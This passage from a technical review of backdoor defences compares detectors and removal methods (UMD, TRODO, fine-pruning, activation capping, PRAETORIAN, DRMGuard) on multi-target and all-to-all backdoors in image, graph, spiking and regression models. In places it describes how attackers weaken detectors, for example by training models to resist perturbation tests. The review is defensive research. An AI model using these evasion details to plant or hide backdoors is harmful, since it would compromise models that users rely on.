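UMD computes the MAD only from pairs outside S, so the suspected pairs inside S cannot distort the baseline. A single natural backdoor in S has little effect on the score, because the score uses the median of the whole set.

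The threshold depends on N, the number of pairs outside S:

θ = Φ⁻¹(0.95^(1/N))

Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal distribution. As the number of ordinary values grows, the largest of them tends to be more extreme, so the threshold has to rise. For ten classes and ten selected pairs, N is 80 and the threshold is about 3.22, compared with the fixed cut-off of 2 in Neural Cleanse. For 43 classes and 43 selected pairs, the threshold is about 4.02.

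### Results on 280 backdoored models

Xiang and colleagues tested UMD on 280 backdoored models trained on CIFAR-10, German traffic signs and Imagenette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Besides single-target and all-to-all backdoors, they planted mappings of 2 to 40 randomly chosen class pairs. Half of the attacks on CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs used a faint X across the whole image, and the rest used a small coloured patch. After leaving out two kinds of patch attack on Imagenette that mostly failed, they had only attacks that succeeded at least 78 per cent of the time.

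UMD ran one search for faint patterns and another for patches, and flagged a model if either raised an alarm. The researchers compared it with Neural Cleanse, PT-RED, ABS, K-Arm and meta-neural Trojan detection (MNTD). For ABS, K-Arm and MNTD, they used the known models to set thresholds that would flag 5 per cent of clean models.

The table shows the percentage of CIFAR-10 models that each method judged correctly. The last column averages the four settings with more than one target. A dash marks methods whose false-alarm rate the researchers set in advance.

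| Detector | Clean | Single target | 2 pairs | 5 pairs | 8 pairs | All-to-all | Multi-target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UMD | 90 | 90 | 90 | 95 | 85 | 95 | 91 |
| K-Arm | – | 100 | 90 | 70 | 65 | 45 | 68 |
| PT-RED | 70 | 55 | 40 | 35 | 30 | 45 | 38 |
| MNTD | – | 45 | 65 | 40 | 25 | 0 | 33 |
| Neural Cleanse | 60 | 55 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 30 | 25 |
| ABS | – | 90 | 40 | 15 | 20 | 20 | 24 |

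UMD did about equally well whatever the number of targets. K-Arm was better against a single target but got worse as the number of pairs grew. Neural Cleanse flagged 40 per cent of clean models and only 25 per cent of multi-target ones, so an alarm from it would not help a user detect a multi-target backdoor.

PT-RED's low scores may be due as much to the triggers as to the mappings. Half of the models had a patch trigger, and PT-RED's developers had already found that the basic version could not detect patches. PT-RED also missed almost half of the single-target backdoors, even though these fit its assumption.

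On the other datasets, K-Arm came closer to UMD. In the multi-target settings, UMD detected an average of 90 per cent of traffic-sign models, compared with 84 per cent for K-Arm, and 84 per cent of Imagenette models, compared with 74 per cent. UMD's main advantage is that it didn't need known examples to set its threshold.

Each of the three datasets had only ten clean models, of which UMD wrongly flagged one, one and two respectively. One false alarm in ten is compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent, so these tests are too small to establish how often UMD would wrongly flag an honest supplier's model.

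When UMD detected an all-to-all backdoor, it identified 98 per cent of the class pairs on CIFAR-10, 86 per cent on traffic signs and 65 per cent on Imagenette. Xiang and colleagues suspect that natural backdoors interfered with detection of the pairs on Imagenette. Weaker attacks also make the pairs harder to find. On CIFAR-10, UMD detected every all-to-all model trained with 1,500 poisoned images but identified only 70 per cent of the class pairs, compared with 92 per cent for models trained with 3,000.

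The researchers did not count the pairs that UMD flagged wrongly. They point out that it can flag at most K of the K(K−1) pairs, so the share it flags among pairs the backdoor does not use must be small. That is less reassuring for a backdoor with only two pairs, where a few wrong pairs could outnumber the right ones.

### Why trigger size alone is not enough

The grouping step makes UMD more complicated, so Xiang and colleagues checked whether it was necessary. They applied the outlier test directly to all 90 trigger sizes in each of 40 multi-target CIFAR-10 models and 10 clean ones. A second version also required a suspicious pair to transfer well to and from some other pair, still without building a group.

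| Method | Backdoored models detected | Clean models wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger size only | 40 of 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Trigger size and one good transfer | 40 of 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Full UMD | 38 of 40 | 1 of 10 |

The size-only version still flagged every clean model when the confidence level rose from 95 to 99.9 per cent. A much higher threshold might have separated clean models from backdoored ones, but a defender would not know where to set it. Unusually small triggers were evidently common in clean models, as the work on natural backdoors suggests. Large groups of pairs that shared one trigger were much rarer.

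### Ten triggers in one model

Li and colleagues got much worse results when they ran UMD on their ten-trigger CIFAR-10 models. They also tested Neural Cleanse, *MM-BD* and RNP-U, which makes the model unlearn its ordinary features before looking for the backdoor. All four methods performed well when the ten triggers shared one target, but their AUROC was nearly 50 per cent lower when every trigger followed the next-class rule, and nearly 40 per cent lower with random targets. RNP-U did best throughout, but none could identify the target classes in the multi-target models.

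Under the next-class rule, every class is a target, so a defender would learn little from a list of targets. A list of class pairs would be more useful, but Li and colleagues did not score UMD on producing one. If each of the ten triggers were instead assigned a class at random, a list of targets would be informative, because on average only about 6.5 of the ten classes would be targets.

UMD was designed for one shared trigger, which probably explains its difficulty with random targets. Each target class accounts for nine pairs, so six or seven targets account for 54 or 63 of the 90. UMD removes one group of at most ten pairs and treats the rest as normal, but more than half of the rest also have small planted triggers, so the selected group no longer looks unusual. Neural Cleanse fails for the same reason when most of the classes are targets.

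This explanation does not work as well for the next-class rule. All ten triggers share the same ten class pairs, so any trigger the search recovered should work on all ten. Part of the difficulty may be that no trigger succeeded more than 86 per cent of the time in ResNet-18, while UMD's search normally requires 90 per cent. To reach that figure, the search may have to add ordinary features of the target class, which do not transfer to other pairs. But UMD worked despite a similar success rate in its own experiments, where the faint X averaged 87.3 per cent in all-to-all models, so the cause remains unclear.

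A simple extension lets UMD handle a few triggers with separate targets. The defender selects several groups of class pairs instead of one, then compares each group with the pairs that belong to none of them. Xiang and colleagues tested this on ten CIFAR-10 models with three triggers each, selecting five groups per model. UMD flagged all ten models and identified 28 of the 30 triggers, but it also detected two false groups.

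Three triggers with different targets affect 27 of the 90 pairs, which leaves 63 for comparison. With a separate trigger for every class, none would be left. But more triggers can also help the defender. When *DeBackdoor* tested an attack with many triggers and several targets, other detectors tended to do better as the number of triggers increased, because the attack left more traces in the model.

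### Triggers that the search cannot represent

UMD can recover a trigger only if its search covers the kind of change the trigger makes. A search for patches may miss a slight warping of the image, and a defender does not know in advance which kind of trigger to expect. For more complicated triggers, Xiang and colleagues looked for a fixed change to the network's internal features instead of the pixels. A trigger can alter each image differently and still shift those features in a similar way.

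With this search, UMD detected 90 per cent of CIFAR-10 models whose trigger was a pattern blended over the image, whether the backdoor had two, five, eight or all ten pairs. It also detected all ten models with an invisible trigger that varied from image to image, but each of these had only one target.

UMD was also tested on two attacks that give it less evidence. It detected 8 of 10 one-to-one backdoors, even though these plant only one class pair and UMD needs a group of pairs. The other pairs came from collateral damage, in which the trigger also affects source classes the attacker did not choose. In some of these models, the trigger sent more than 80 per cent of images from one such class to the target. UMD detected only 6 of 10 single-target models with a clean-label attack.

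The paper calls several of these attacks adaptive, but they all existed before UMD, and none involved training the model specifically to stop triggers from transferring between pairs. The results therefore show how UMD performs against a range of known attacks, but give little evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who knows how it works.

Ordinary changes to the training method can also make detection less accurate. Mirzaei, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *Scanning Trojaned Models Using Out-of-Distribution Samples*, tested UMD on models that had undergone adversarial training, in which a network learns from deliberately perturbed images so that small changes affect it less. On all-to-all backdoors, UMD's accuracy was 76.1 per cent for normally trained models and 57.7 per cent for adversarially trained ones, where guessing would give 50.

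### The cost of checking every pair

Searching by pair need not take much longer than searching by class. PT-RED took an average of 698 seconds per CIFAR-10 model, compared with 912 seconds for Neural Cleanse on the same hardware. Each of PT-RED's 90 searches used images from only one source class, while each of Neural Cleanse's ten searches used images from nine. If both methods use the same number of images per class and steps per search, the total computation is the same. The earlier estimate of 169 days for a thousand classes was based on a search by pair taking as long as a search by class, so it may be too high for PT-RED.

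UMD took about 0.3 hours per model on CIFAR-10, 2.5 hours on traffic signs and 4.3 hours on Imagenette. Xiang and colleagues consider these times acceptable for a check that a user runs once, and say faster search methods could shorten them.

The transfer measurements add to the computing time. With 1,000 classes, there are 999,000 triggers and almost a trillion ordered combinations of two pairs. Applying one trigger to all the clean images shows its effect on every pair, so the defender does not need to test each combination separately. But with ten images per class, applying every trigger to every image still requires about 10 billion classifications. At 5,000 per second, these would take 23 days, in addition to the time for the searches.

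UMD takes even longer on larger images and networks. Mirzaei and colleagues report that, on five rounds of image classifiers from TrojAI, it took more than 5 hours per model in the fastest round and more than 25 hours in the slowest. Their own detector, TRODO, took about two to three minutes per model.

### Detectors that do not need the mapping

TRODO is faster because it does not try to find out which classes are involved. It starts with images that belong to none of the model's classes, such as heavily distorted photographs. A classifier should not be confident about these. The defender makes a small change to each image x, designed to raise the model's highest class probability, and measures the increase:

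S(x) = p_max(x + change) − p_max(x)

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that a backdoor creates "blind spots", regions where the model confidently assigns strange images to a class. A small change can push an image into such a region, so the average increase in confidence should be larger in a backdoored model. The test measures increases in confidence for any class, so it needs neither a single target nor a group of pairs. The threshold comes from a clean reference model, which can be trained on a different dataset.

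The next table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over five datasets. For each dataset and mapping, the test used 160 backdoored models and 160 clean ones.

| Detector | Single target | All-to-all |
|---|---|---|
| TRODO | 90.7 | 87.5 |
| UMD | 75.4 | 76.1 |
| MM-BD | 79.3 | 48.7 |
| K-Arm | 65.0 | 54.2 |
| Neural Cleanse | 55.0 | 23.1 |

UMD again did equally well on both mappings, although its accuracy was lower than in its developers' experiments. Neural Cleanse's score of 23.1 per cent is strangely low, since a detector that labelled every model clean would score 50 per cent. Neural Cleanse must have wrongly flagged at least 54 per cent of the clean models, even if it missed every backdoored one. The older methods may have been set up or scored incorrectly, so the size of TRODO's lead is uncertain.

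An attacker who controls training can weaken TRODO too. Mirzaei and colleagues trained all-to-all models to respond less to the small changes, which reduced the detector's accuracy from 87.5 to 75.9 per cent. The same attack reduced accuracy only from 90.7 to 87.1 per cent when the backdoor had a single target.

TRODO's verdict is enough for a user who can reject the model. A user who wants to know which predictions to distrust needs more information, which several other recent detectors provide only in part. *Model X-ray* (2024) examines the boundaries between a model's classes. It can precisely identify a single target, but it detects multi-target backdoors less well. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* reports weight anomalies in all-to-all models that suggest every class is a target, but the anomalies alone do not show which source class is sent to each target.

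## Can a backdoor be removed without knowing its targets?

A backdoor can sometimes be removed without knowing its targets. Several removal methods treat the whole network without using the target classes. One of them disabled ten all-to-all backdoors with little loss of accuracy, although each class pair in those models had its own trigger. The same method failed on some single-target backdoors. Other methods often leave more than half of the attacks working when a model has several targets.

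### Retraining on a recovered trigger

The patching step in Neural Cleanse, which retrains the model on correctly labelled images with and without a recovered trigger, depends on detection. If δ̂ is the recovered trigger and y the true class of image x, the training reduces

loss(y, f(x)) + loss(y, f(δ̂(x)))

The first term preserves clean accuracy, and the second teaches the network to ignore the trigger. The formula does not include the target class. The defender needs it only to find δ̂, which involves searching for a change that leads to a particular class.

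Any mistake in detection therefore carries over into the repair. Neural Cleanse had little effect on the backdoors with two or more targets that Wang, Tian and colleagues tested, because it classified those models as clean and so removed nothing. If the detector flags the wrong class, the defender retrains the model on a change that may have nothing to do with the backdoor.

Knowing the correct target does not guarantee that the backdoor can be removed. In its experiments on single-target CIFAR-10 models, *MM-BD* supplied the true target to Neural Cleanse, so detection could not fail. After the repair, the attack success rate still ranged from 13.4 to 93.2 per cent, depending on the trigger and the number of source classes. The repair also reduced clean accuracy from 91.6 to 76.7 per cent in one group of models. According to *MM-BD*, the result depends heavily on how well the search recovers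 the trigger and on training settings such as the step size.

### Repairing the class pairs that UMD finds

UMD looks for class pairs that respond to the same trigger. When the backdoor is class-dependent, it gives the defender a recovered trigger to use in retraining. Xiang and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 models with two, five, eight or all ten class pairs. For each pair UMD detected, they put the recovered trigger on clean images of the source class, kept the correct labels and retrained the model.

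The repair reduced the average attack success rate to 11.2 per cent or less in every setting. With eight pairs, the rate fell from 91.2 to 7.2 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly, by at most 0.5 percentage points with two, five or eight pairs and by 1.8 points, from 93.7 to 91.9 per cent, for the all-to-all models.

These averages cover only the models in which UMD had found the backdoor. It missed 15 per cent of the models with eight pairs, and a user would have left those unrepaired. If the missed backdoors worked as well as the average one, the success rate over all the models would be

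0.85 × 7.2 + 0.15 × 91.2 = 19.8 per cent

which is nearly three times the figure for the repaired models alone.

UMD can also find a backdoor but miss some of its class pairs. That mattered little on CIFAR-10, but UMD missed about a third of the pairs in all-to-all models on Imagenette, where Xiang and colleagues did not report a repair. Because all the pairs share one trigger, a network that learns to ignore it on cats and trucks might also ignore it on ships, but it could equally learn to ignore it only on cats and trucks. A cautious defender could put each recovered trigger on images from every class and keep their correct labels, so that the repair would not depend on having the right mapping.

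### Fine-tuning and fine-pruning

A defender who has found no trigger can fine-tune the model by training it further on clean images. This may not remove the backdoor if a neuron responds only to the trigger and outputs zero on every clean image. With the activation function that most image networks use, that neuron's weights then receive no gradient during fine-tuning, so they hardly change.

Fine-pruning tries to delete such neurons:

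1. Run clean images through the model and record how active each neuron is.
2. Delete the least active neurons, up to a chosen limit.
3. Fine-tune the remaining network to recover lost accuracy.

Wang, Tian and colleagues argue that fine-pruning should work poorly on class-dependent backdoors, because the neurons that recognise the class of a triggered image are also active on clean images, so the method keeps them.

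Wang, Tian and colleagues deleted 20 per cent of the channels in the network's second layer. A channel is a group of neurons that apply the same filter. They used 10,000 clean images, far more than most defenders would have. The backdoor's trigger was the small white square, and the poisoning rate was 5 per cent. The table shows average attack success rates over five runs, in per cent, with the standard deviation after pruning.

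| Targets | No defence | After fine-pruning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4 | 1.3 ± 0.7 |
| 2 | 89.2 | 79.3 ± 17.6 |
| 5 | 87.6 | 71.5 ± 18.5 |
| 8 | 87.4 | 47.1 ± 40.4 |
| 10 | 86.7 | 5.8 ± 10.1 |

The step from one target to two fits the argument well, but the result in the last row does not. Fine-pruning removed almost all of the ten-target backdoor, even though that backdoor depends most on recognising the class.

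Damage to the classifier cannot fully explain this. A network that still detected the trigger but could no longer recognise the picture would pick the right one of ten targets about 10 per cent of the time. The average was lower, so pruning probably stopped the network from detecting the trigger in most runs.

This suggests a gap in the argument. A class-dependent backdoor needs a trigger detector as well as the neurons that recognise classes, and only the class neurons have to be active on clean images. If the detector occupies a few channels that are inactive when the trigger is absent, fine-pruning can still delete it. Whether a network develops such a separate detector may vary between training runs, which would also explain the large spread. With eight targets, a standard deviation of 40 points means that pruning nearly removed the backdoor in some runs and had very little effect in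 others.

The ten-target result is also less reassuring at other settings. At a poisoning rate of 0.4 per cent, attacks using the next-class rule still succeeded 29.6 per cent of the time after fine-pruning, while those using the improved mapping that Wang, Tian and colleagues designed succeeded 60.0 per cent of the time. Both mappings have ten targets and use the same trigger, so the number of targets alone does not predict whether pruning will work.

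### Five methods against ten triggers

Li and colleagues tried fine-tuning, fine-pruning and three other methods on their ten-trigger CIFAR-10 models, with 500 clean images for each defence.

Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) trains the backdoored network to match the internal activations of a fine-tuned copy. Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) deletes neurons that are unusually sensitive to weight changes, because small, deliberately harmful ones tend to make a backdoored network output the target class even on clean images. This symptom may be harder to find in an all-to-all model, which has no single target class. The Anti-Backdoor Model (ABM) exploits interactions between triggers and is meant to work without invasive changes to the network.

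Each cell in the table gives the remaining attack success rate (per cent, averaged over the ten triggers), followed by the loss of clean accuracy (percentage points).

| Method | One target | Next-class rule | Random targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 98.2 | 82.4 | 87.8 |
| Fine-tuning | 78.7 (−2.6) | 68.2 (−1.6) | 86.3 (−2.1) |
| Fine-pruning | 65.1 (−11.0) | 64.3 (−5.8) | 80.1 (−6.4) |
| NAD | 30.8 (−8.5) | 53.5 (−8.0) | 62.9 (−6.0) |
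| ANP | 9.7 (−8.7) | 67.5 (−6.8) | 79.1 (−6.8) |
| ABM | 25.7 (−4.5) | 48.7 (−4.2) | 66.2 (−3.8) |

These averages are calculated from the individual trigger results because a few of Li and colleagues' printed averages differ from those results by about two points. Their text also gives 58.7 per cent for ABM under the next-class rule, which matches neither figure.

ANP's results varied the most with the choice of targets. It removed most of the backdoor when all ten triggers led to one class, but about two-thirds of the attacks still worked under the next-class rule, and more still worked with random targets. All three cases used ten triggers, so the number of triggers cannot explain the difference.

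The random-target backdoors, which most likely give each trigger one fixed target, survived every removal method better than the all-to-all backdoors did. The all-to-all backdoors did better against checks such as IBD-PSC, which look for unusually stable predictions. All-to-all backdoors may be easier to remove because the model must both detect the trigger and recognise the input's class, so disrupting either one makes the attack fail. With a fixed target, the model only needs to detect the trigger.

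The results for individual triggers give this limited support. Under the next-class rule, fine-tuning had the most effect on two triggers that cover the whole image, a blended pattern and a faint wave of light and dark stripes. Their success rates fell from 77.2 to 25.1 per cent and from 88.0 to 51.3 per cent respectively. The other eight triggers still worked between 69 and 81 per cent of the time. With a single target, fine-tuning had almost no effect on the same two triggers, which kept success rates of about 99 per cent. Wang, Tian and colleagues point out that a pattern over the whole image makes the picture harder to recognise. That would leave a class-dependent backdoor less able to withstand further damage, but would not matter to a single-target one. Covering the whole image cannot be the full explanation, though, because a colour filter also covers it and its success rate fell only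 from 88.4 to 75.5 per cent.

Some of the figures are hard to believe, however. With random targets and no defence, the success rates of the checkerboard patch and its slightly altered version added up to 95 per cent, as one would expect if the network could hardly tell them apart. After ANP, the rates were 65.5 and 83.6 per cent, a total of 149. ANP deletes neurons, which should not make a network much better at distinguishing two similar patches. The difference between one target and several is still large enough to take seriously, but small differences between methods are unreliable.

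Combining methods may work better. In preliminary tests, Li and colleagues first made the model unlearn in a way that exposes the backdoor, then applied fine-tuning, ANP or Anti-Backdoor Learning. The attack success rate fell to 3 per cent or less, and clean accuracy stayed above 90 per cent. They do not separate the results by the three labelling rules, so it is unclear whether the combination solves the multi-target problem.

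### Capping the activations

The removal method in *MM-BD*, called MM-BM, leaves every weight as it is and limits how active each neuron can become. If a neuron would normally output a, the repaired network uses

min(a, z)

where z is that neuron's cap. The defender looks for the lowest caps that keep accuracy on a few clean images above a chosen level, such as 95 per cent. In practice, the procedure starts with caps too high to have any effect and lowers them by gradient descent, reducing

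average of [new class score − old class score]² + λ · (total size of the caps)

The squared term keeps the scores for clean images close to their original values. It also prevents the network from becoming ever more confident about the few images available, which helps when the defender has only 20 per class. The search adjusts λ so that the accuracy requirement holds.

Suppose a neuron outputs between 0 and 3 on clean images but 10 when the trigger is present. Fine-pruning has to keep this neuron because the classifier uses it for clean images. Capping its output at 3 doesn't change its response to clean images, but lowers its response to the trigger from 10 to 3. If another neuron outputs 0 on all clean images, it can be capped at 0, which has the same effect as deleting it. Capping can therefore do what pruning does and also limit neurons that respond to both clean images and the trigger.

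*MM-BD* compares the methods on single-target CIFAR-10 models with five triggers, using each trigger once with one source class and once with nine. Four triggers are local: a changed pixel, two kinds of patch and a blended noisy patch. The fifth is a faint chessboard pattern over the whole image. The table gives average percentages, rounded to whole numbers.

| Method | Clean images per class | Success left, local triggers | Success left, chessboard | Clean accuracy |
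|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 96 | 100 | 91 |
| Retraining on the recovered trigger, true target supplied | 500 | 44 | 39 | 86 |
| Fine-pruning | 500 | 78 | 42 | 91 |
| NAD | 250 | 4 | 3 | 85 |
| MM-BM | 20 | 7 | 99 | 89 |
| MM-BM | 500 | 2 | 54 | 90 |

MM-BM was the most accurate of the methods that removed the local triggers, and also the fastest, at about 25 seconds per model. But with 20 images per class it had no effect on the chessboard pattern. That pattern raises the internal activations only slightly above their normal range, so a cap high enough for clean images lets the trigger through as well. *MM-BD* suggests applying another method, such as fine-pruning, after the caps and reports that this greatly reduces the success of all the attacks.

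The method does not use the target classes, so it can be applied unchanged to a model with ten of them. *MM-BD* applied it to the ten all-to-all models from its detection experiment. The average attack success rate fell to 1.7 per cent, and clean accuracy was 89.3 per cent. A classifier with that accuracy gets 10.7 per cent of clean images wrong, or about 1.2 per cent for each of the nine wrong classes if the errors are evenly spread. The remaining success rate is therefore close to what ordinary mistakes would produce.

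This is the best removal result for an all-to-all mapping among these experiments, but it does not test the harder case, in which all classes share one trigger. Because each class pair had its own patch, the network could learn ten separate shortcuts, each with the abnormally strong response that the caps are designed to suppress. Wang, Tian and colleagues saw no sign of such overfitting in models with one shared trigger and more than one target. If the trigger's activations stay within the normal range, as they nearly do for the chessboard, the caps will not block it.

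Caps may also work against a shared trigger, because some part of the network still has to register that the trigger is present. If the neurons that do this barely activate on clean images, their caps will be close to zero and will block the trigger's signal, whatever the mapping. An experiment with one white square and ten targets would show which of these effects is stronger.

Removal can also help when detection has failed. Attackers who control training can lower the maximum-margin score that *MM-BD* uses to detect a backdoor. Against such attackers in *MM-BD*'s tests, MM-BM still reduced the average attack success rate to 2.3 per cent, with a clean accuracy of 85.8 per cent. A user could therefore apply the caps to every downloaded model without first checking it for a backdoor, though clean models would lose a little accuracy.

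### Clean data, the trigger and the mapping

More clean images improved MM-BM considerably, but they do not explain why results for fine-pruning differ between tests. Against a small patch with a single target, the attack's success rate after fine-pruning was 1.3 per cent with 10,000 clean images, 89.5 per cent with 5,000 and 22.9 per cent with 500. Accuracy is also reported for the last two tests. The network was as accurate as before in the 5,000-image test, from *MM-BD*, but lost 11 percentage points in the 500-image test, by Li and colleagues. The success rate may depend more on how much accuracy the defender is willing to give up than on how many clean images are available.

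The trigger can matter more than the number of targets. MM-BM removed all-to-all backdoors that used patch triggers but failed on single-target backdoors that used a chessboard trigger. A researcher who tested only patches would conclude that the mapping made no difference, and one who tested only the chessboard would conclude that the method did not work at all.

Wang, Tian and colleagues added a second target while keeping the white square, network and poisoning rate the same. The attack's success rate after fine-pruning rose from 1.3 to 79.3 per cent, which is the clearest evidence that the mapping matters. With ten targets, however, pruning removed the backdoor almost completely, so class dependence makes pruning unreliable but not useless.

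Unreliable removal is a particular problem for users who never found the trigger, because they can measure only clean accuracy, which may look the same whether the repair succeeded or failed. The researchers all knew the trigger and could measure how often it still worked. Fine-pruning worked against the eight-target backdoor in some runs and not in others, and a user without the trigger could not tell whether it had worked on their model.

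## Does the same problem arise outside image classification?

The problem also arises in other models, but in a different form. Graph networks and spiking networks often have classes, so a detector that looks for one target class can miss other target classes. A model that outputs numbers or sentences has no classes to search, so defenders need some other sign of a backdoor. Several of the signs they use should work with any number of targets if each trigger always produces the same output. There is much less evidence about triggers whose output depends on the input, as in an all-to-all backdoor.

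### Graph networks

A graph neural network can classify the nodes of a network, such as scientific papers linked by citations. It computes each node's label from the features of that node and its neighbours, so the attacker can leave a node unchanged and attach a few extra nodes to it as the trigger. The training nodes that receive a trigger and a false label are called victims.

*Trapping Attacker in Dilemma* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRAETORIAN, a defence for training a classifier on a poisoned graph. It starts from the fact that a trigger must strongly influence the victim's prediction. The total influence is Δ = E + I, where E is the sum of the effects each trigger node has alone and I is the extra effect of the nodes acting together. At least one of E and I must therefore be Δ/2 or more.

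PRAETORIAN estimates both parts for every node. To estimate a node's individual influence, it hides the node's features and measures how much the predictions for its neighbours change. It also tests how well a second network can reconstruct the hidden features from the surrounding nodes. Features that are easy to reconstruct suggest a repeated pattern, such as a trigger made of several similar nodes.

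Neither score involves the target class. The number of targets matters only when PRAETORIAN turns the scores into a list of victims. It ranks the labelled nodes by suspicion and cuts the ranking at the largest gap. If there is one target, the victims share a label, so PRAETORIAN goes down the ranking and collects nodes with that label until it reaches three nodes in a row with other labels. This would leave out the victims of a second target, so for several targets it instead groups the nodes above the gap by label, keeps each group of at least five and looks for trigger nodes around each group separately.

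The table shows the results in per cent. Precision is the share of flagged nodes that were victims or triggers, and recall is the share of victims or triggers that PRAETORIAN flagged. DPGBA and UGBA are published attacks.

| Setting | Attack success before | Attack success after | Victims, precision / recall | Triggers, precision / recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target, average of four attacks on four datasets | 85.0 | 0.55 | 98.5 / 94.6 | 98.6 / 91.2 |
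| Several targets, DPGBA | 90.4 | 0.0 | 92.1 / 100 | 92.5 / 94.5 |
| Several targets, UGBA | 96.0 | 2.2 | 94.2 / 96.0 | 93.3 / 92.5 |

Precision was somewhat lower with several targets, but this had little effect on the final result, and clean accuracy did not fall. The defence still depends on knowing each false label, because its last step trains the classifier not to assign that label to the suspicious nodes. When Yang and colleagues only deleted the nodes and retrained the classifier, the single-target attacks still succeeded 66.1 per cent of the time on average.

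They argue that the same grouping should work for all-to-all attacks because it does not require the mapping. This is plausible for the scores, but the minimum group size could be a problem. Their main tests on Cora, a citation network with seven classes, used only ten victims. If an attacker spread these over all seven labels, each group would have one or two nodes and PRAETORIAN would skip the repair. Requiring 11 nodes per group had a similar effect in their single-target tests on Cora, raising average attack success after the defence from 0.4 to 46.2 per cent. However, an all-to-all backdoor would probably work poorly with so few examples, and an attacker who added more would create groups large enough to find.

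PRAETORIAN's effectiveness seems to depend more on the trigger than on the number of targets. Attacks using a one-node trigger, attached only to victims whose labels were already correct, still succeeded up to 18.1 per cent of the time. Large, noisy triggers could keep the success rate above 80 per cent, but they required conspicuous changes to the graph.

### Spiking networks

In a spiking neural network, neurons communicate through brief pulses. Each neuron adds its inputs over time to a quantity called the membrane potential and emits a pulse when this passes a threshold. These networks are often used with event cameras, which record changes in brightness instead of complete pictures.

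*Unsupervised Backdoor Detection and Mitigation for Spiking Neural Networks* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adapts the maximum-margin test from *MM-BD*, using average membrane potential instead of raw scores to measure each class's lead. For single-target backdoors, the detector found 90 to 100 per cent of the backdoored models in each test and wrongly flagged 10 to 20 per cent of clean ones.

Because the detector tests only the most suspicious class, it needs a calibrated threshold for all-to-all backdoors. Li, Liu and colleagues used recordings of 11 hand gestures to compare ten clean models with ten backdoored under the next-class rule. The detector separated target classes from the classes of clean models with an AUROC of 0.84. Averaging the leads of all 11 classes might give a clearer result, since an all-to-all backdoor should raise most of them.

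The all-to-all models in *MM-BD* had a different patch for each class pair, but these models had one fixed trigger. The result is therefore some evidence that the margin can reveal a trigger shared by all the classes. The evidence is limited because the attack succeeded only 63.9 per cent of the time. Doubling the amount of poisoned data reduced its success rate to 11.8 per cent, and a trigger that varied between inputs did not work.

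Li, Liu and colleagues' removal method also resembles the one in *MM-BD*, which caps activations. A spiking neuron outputs only 0 or 1, so there is no activation to cap. They instead limit the weights between early layers, using a small set of unlabelled clean recordings to choose the upper and lower bounds. The method needs no target class, and it reduced the success rate of the all-to-all attack from 63.9 to 16.0 per cent.

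Damage to the classifier may explain part of the reduction. When the same kind of trigger had one target, the limits lowered clean accuracy from 98.1 to 72.2 per cent. Similar damage would also weaken an all-to-all backdoor, because it has to recognise the gesture. But losing about a quarter of the accuracy would not explain losing three quarters of the attack's success, so the limits probably also weakened the response to the trigger.

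With a single target, the defender can recover most of the lost accuracy by using the repaired network only for inputs that the original network assigns to the suspected class. This raised clean accuracy to 96.3 per cent. In an all-to-all model, every class is a target, so the defender would have to run every input through the repaired network and would recover none of the lost accuracy.

Trigger-dependent backdoors work better in spiking networks, at least when the triggers are easy to tell apart. *T-Backdoor* (Miah, Vu and Bi, 2026) uses triggers that change only the timing of a recording, by delaying it, changing its speed or swapping some of its frames. For example, each amount of delay can have its own target, much as each strength of a single mark does in One-to-N. The table gives the average attack success, in per cent, with three, four and five targets.

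| Trigger | N-MNIST (digits) | N-Caltech101 (objects) | CIFAR10-DVS (objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | 100 / 100 / 100 | 100 / 99.9 / 99.7 | 99.7 / 99.2 / 99.5 |
| Speed | 100 / 100 / 98.0 | 99.8 / 97.1 / 78.9 | 98.9 / 89.3 / 65.8 |
| Swapped frames | 100 / 87.7 / 67.2 | 66.3 / 49.6 / 68.1 | 94.9 / 67.9 / 58.2 |

Miah, Vu and Bi describe the attack's success with several targets as near-perfect, but only delays reach that level on all three datasets. Swaps probably do worse because some of them are so similar. In a ten-frame recording, the versions with three, four and five swaps differ from one another by only one or two pairs of neighbouring frames.

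Their defence results are for models with one target, so they don't show whether extra targets make detection harder. They do cast doubt on the detector of Li, Liu and colleagues, which found none of the backdoors on N-Caltech101. Some of these used older triggers that add a pattern to the recording, although the detector's developers had reported detecting at least 90 per cent of models with such triggers on that dataset.

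### Models that output numbers

A regression model predicts continuous values. For example, a driver-monitoring system might use a picture of a face to predict two angles that describe where the person is looking. An attacker can choose any pair of angles as the target, so a defender cannot run a separate search for each possible target as Neural Cleanse does.

Du, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Deep Regression Models Against Backdoor Attacks*, avoid choosing a target. Their method, DRMGuard, looks for a small change that makes the model give nearly the same output for every image. It trains a generator G, which turns an image x into an altered image G(x), to minimise

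λ₁ · V + average of |G(x) − x| + λ₂ · R

V is the variance of the model's outputs for the altered images, averaged over the components of the output. The middle term keeps the changes small. R measures how much the directions of the internal features vary compared with those for clean images. It is included because Du and colleagues found that triggered images have features pointing in nearly the same direction. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term.

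DRMGuard flags the model if the average change is smaller than 3 per cent of the size of the largest clean image, measured by pixel values. It does not compare targets, so adding more of them cannot hide the backdoor by making small triggers look normal.

Du and colleagues tested this on gaze-estimation models with two triggers. Each trigger warped the image differently and had its own pair of target angles. DRMGuard detected all ten backdoored models and wrongly flagged one of ten clean ones, an accuracy of 95 per cent. It got the same result with a single target on that dataset. On three other datasets, its accuracy with one target ranged from 70 to 100 per cent, so the two-target result may not hold for every task.

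A defender who finds one trigger can reject the model, but may need to find the others to repair it. DRMGuard repairs a model by retraining it on images with the recovered trigger and the correct outputs. If the search recovers only one of two triggers, the other may still work after retraining. The two-target test measured only detection. A defender could repeat the search and repair several times, as Wang, Yao and colleagues did for nine triggers with a single target.

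A regression backdoor could also depend on the input. Suppose a trigger makes the model report every gaze direction 10 degrees too far to the right. If y is the correct output and c the fixed shift, then

variance(y + c) = variance(y)

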